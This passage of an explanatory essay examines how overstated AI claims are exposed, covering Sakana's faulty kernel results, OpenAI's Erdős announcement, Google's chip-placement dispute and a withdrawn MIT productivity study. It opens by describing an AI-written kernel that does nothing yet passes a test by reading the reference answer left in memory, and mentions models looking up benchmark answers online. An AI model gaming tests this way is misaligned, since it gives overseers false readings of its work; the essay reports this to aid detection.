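1. The testing program calculates the right answer with ordinary code, which leaves the answer in the chip's memory.
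2. The AI's kernel asks for memory in which to put its own answer and receives the same stretch.
3. The kernel does nothing.
4. The testing program finds the right answer in memory, marks the kernel correct and records a time close to zero.

Sakana apologised the day after publishing and promised to revise the paper. It seems to have believed its figures, so this was closer to an honest error than a lie. But Beyer's remark about the two test runs suggests that Sakana already had evidence that something was wrong.

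An outsider can sometimes catch an overstated speed with arithmetic alone. If a calculation has to read 4 gigabytes of data and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the calculation must take at least 2 milliseconds. If a company reports 0.1 milliseconds, its test is broken.

Rerunning Sakana's own test would not have exposed the error, because the same faulty code would have given the same faulty result, so the tester has to change something about the test. NIST, the US standards agency, cites an example from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead judges the AI's code on tasks that the AI could not see while it was improving the code.

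### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 a specialist corrected an OpenAI claim without running any tests. Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, had dealt with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, described this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

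Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported within days. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that Bloom's site marks a problem "open" when he personally does not know how to solve it. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil announced new mathematics when OpenAI's own evidence showed a useful literature search. Weil's claim therefore fits the definition of an overstatement better than Sakana's mistake does. The error was about what GPT-5 had done that month and has no bearing on what later models can do.

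Outsiders can also notice a discrepancy when a company edits its announcement. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) noticed that OpenAI had raised some of the scores in its announcement of its Astra model. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., taken it down, and put it back up almost two hours later. It said that it could not disclose why, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Nobody has shown that either set of scores was wrong. Correcting a typing error would not be an overstatement, even if the correction made the model look better.

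### Google's chip-placement dispute

The longest-running dispute is over a claim that outsiders could only partly test. A computer chip contains large blocks called macros, mostly memory, and millions of much smaller parts. Engineers have to decide where to put the macros, and a poor layout lengthens wires, slows signals and wastes power.

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that they had trained an AI to arrange a chip's macros, which are large components such as memories. It placed the macros one at a time and learned from a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. They wrote that it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics" in under six hours. They tested it on five blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and have never released those designs.

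Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior researcher at Google, led the internal opposition. He and several colleagues wrote a paper arguing that the AI performed worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, keeping those that help and occasionally accepting one that makes the layout worse to avoid getting stuck. Google refused to publish the paper and fired Chatterjee in March 2022, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*.

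Chatterjee sued, partly under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he accuses Google of fraudulent statements about the method. He also said that Google was pursuing a large cloud computing deal at the time, and that implying it had revolutionary technology when tests showed otherwise would have been unethical. In July 2023 a judge rejected Google's request to throw out his claims (The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023)), but did not rule on the technology.

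*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, gives Google's side. It says that an independent committee at Google found that the experiments in Chatterjee's paper did not support its conclusions. It also quotes a statement that he told a company investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Chatterjee alleges that people who worked under Dean chaired the committee, which, if true, would make it much less independent.

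Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published the first outside test in February 2023, 20 months after the *Nature* paper. Google had released some of its code, but the researchers had to reconstruct the rest. They spent about a year on the work, according to Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. They concluded that the AI did not beat older methods.

Goldie and colleagues answered that the university had not tested their method properly. The researchers then repeated the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they revised in November 2025:

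| Google's objection to the first test | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The AI had no practice on other chips beforehand | They started from a practised version that Google released in August 2024 |
| It had 26 programs gathering experience, and the original had 512 | They used 256, and cited Google's own advice that more would only save time |
| They stopped training too early | They doubled the amount of training that Google's instructions suggest |
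| The test chips used outdated manufacturing technology | They added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process |

The second test covered nine cases, made up of three chip designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. Annealing got the best score on Google's own measure in six cases, and the AI in three. Annealing also produced shorter wiring than the practised AI in seven. But the AI did better in six cases on a timing measure that adds up how late signals arrive. Human experts generally beat the AI on the two larger designs. On one of these, the AI used about 21,500 hours of processor time (counting a graphics chip as ten ordinary processors), and annealing used about 900.

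This is good evidence that the method Google released is not generally better than older ones. Outsiders can't check how the method performed on Google's five TPU blocks, because only Google has copies of them. Google also has evidence in the method's favour. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, its engineers preferred the AI's layouts to those of one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and to those of another by 15 to 1, with four ties. No outsider can repeat that comparison. Google has since used the AI's layouts in three further generations of TPU, with 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. A company would be foolish to put inferior layouts in its most important chips to protect a research paper, but the AI could be good enough for production without being better than a well-run older method.

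People on both sides have interests in the outcome. Andrew Kahng, who helped lead the San Diego tests, is an author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Google's researchers claimed in the *Nature* paper to have beaten. Igor Markov attacked that paper in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, relying partly on the study that Google had refused to publish. Goldie and colleagues complain that he did not disclose co-writing that study or working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The magazine that published Markov's article has since attached a warning that it is investigating his disclosures.

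In September 2023 *Nature* told readers in a note on the paper that critics had questioned its performance claims, and Kahng retracted a commentary he had written to accompany the paper (Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023)). A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues say the editors told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov says the addendum addressed none of the major concerns.

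The dispute was still open in 2026. The simplest way to settle much of it would be for Google to publish results on the public chip designs that other researchers use, but it had not done so. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits Google with the first method of this kind but criticises how much training it needs. *Nature* had published a claim five years earlier that AI of this type had reached the level of human experts, but the 2026 paper's title suggests that some specialists do not think it has.

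### A study of AI with data nobody could see

Researchers can also overstate how much AI helps other people. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a US company with more than 1,000 scientists. He wrote that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials (The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be*). He also reported large gains in patents and new products. Two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it (Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*).

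According to ITC.ua, the first known doubts came from a computer specialist who took them to MIT professors. He had a background in materials science, the field that the paper described, whereas most of the paper's admirers knew economics. Other readers later pointed out that the results were suspiciously tidy, with a clear effect on almost every measure. Real data from a company's laboratories would probably be messier. Ranbaxy's blood test results were also tidier than they should have been.

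MIT reviewed Toner-Rodgers's paper in private and disowned it in May 2025, six months after it appeared. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing student privacy, did not say what was wrong with it. The economists who had praised the paper could not have repeated the study, because Toner-Rodgers did not name the company he studied. This made the paper as hard for outsiders to check as a developer's claim about its own staff, but a university had the authority to investigate it.

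### How quickly re-running works, and on which claims

These cases include a kind of detector that Nikola and Theranos never faced, the outsider who runs a released system and posts the result.

| Case | Who raised the problem | How | Time from claim to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | Users and a rival's researcher | Ran the kernels and read the code | About 1 day |
| Reflection 70B | A testing company and users | Ran the model | 3 days at most |
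| Erdős problems | The website's owner | Knew what "open" meant | Days |
| Toner-Rodgers | A reader trained in materials science | Doubted the data and told MIT | About 6 months |
| Builder.ai | Employees and a newspaper | Described the work inside | At least 9 months |
| Google's chip placement | Staff, then a university | Compared it with older methods | 20 months to the first outside test, and still disputed |
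| Nate | A news site | Reported the use of human labour | About 2 years |

The three fastest corrections all involved something that strangers could inspect, so nobody had to find an inside source, risk a job or wait for an editor's approval. The testers didn't need a reputation either, because anyone who doubted the three-fold slowdown could run the kernel. Hundreds of people may try a much-discussed release on its first day, and rivals have an incentive to look for faults.

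Unlike short selling, re-running a company's tests also works on private companies, such as the start-ups HyperWrite and Sakana. But it earns the tester almost nothing, so it depends on hobbyists, academics, rivals and the few firms that sell test results. It can also take a lot of work. In the Google dispute, a university team had only part of the code and none of the original chip designs, and it needed a year to produce an answer that Google could reject.

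Outsiders can't directly test a company's claims about its internal work. Users can test how well Claude programs, but that won't tell them whether it wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026. Similarly, Nate's customers couldn't tell from a delivered parcel whether software or a person had placed the order. Apart from the company's own staff, only slower detectors, such as investigative journalists and short sellers, can catch overstatements of this kind.

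The table may make detection look faster than it is, because it includes only false claims that were caught. Suppose that developers release 100 systems with false claims, users disprove ten of them within a week, and nobody ever checks the other 90. Anyone who later collects the known cases will find only those ten, and may conclude that false claims about released systems rarely survive for long. Testers are drawn to spectacular claims like Shumer's, and may never check a small start-up that inflates a benchmark score by three points.

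The three fast cases also all began in September 2024 or later, too recently for very long delays to show up. Some older claims about released systems may have been false but forgotten before anyone tested them.

The fast cases may also have involved less deception. Sakana published its kernels, which would have been unwise if it were trying to hide a fake speedup. Prosecutors say Saniger deliberately concealed Nate's contractors. If honest mistakes are easier to find than lies, some of the difference in speed is due to whether the people making the claims were hiding something, rather than how the claims were checked.

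Still, a comparison within one company also supports the explanation for the speed. In the chip dispute, outsiders have made real progress on how Google's released method performs on public designs, but almost none on the five private blocks. The company, the paper and many of the critics are the same in both cases, and the main difference is what the critics could run.

To measure how well re-running catches overstated results, researchers could pick 100 AI releases at random from a single month, test the main claim of each, and count how many of the false claims someone had already exposed. If users had caught most of them, fast exposures like those of Reflection and Sakana would be typical, but if users had caught only one in ten, those two cases would mainly show how much attention a spectacular claim attracts.
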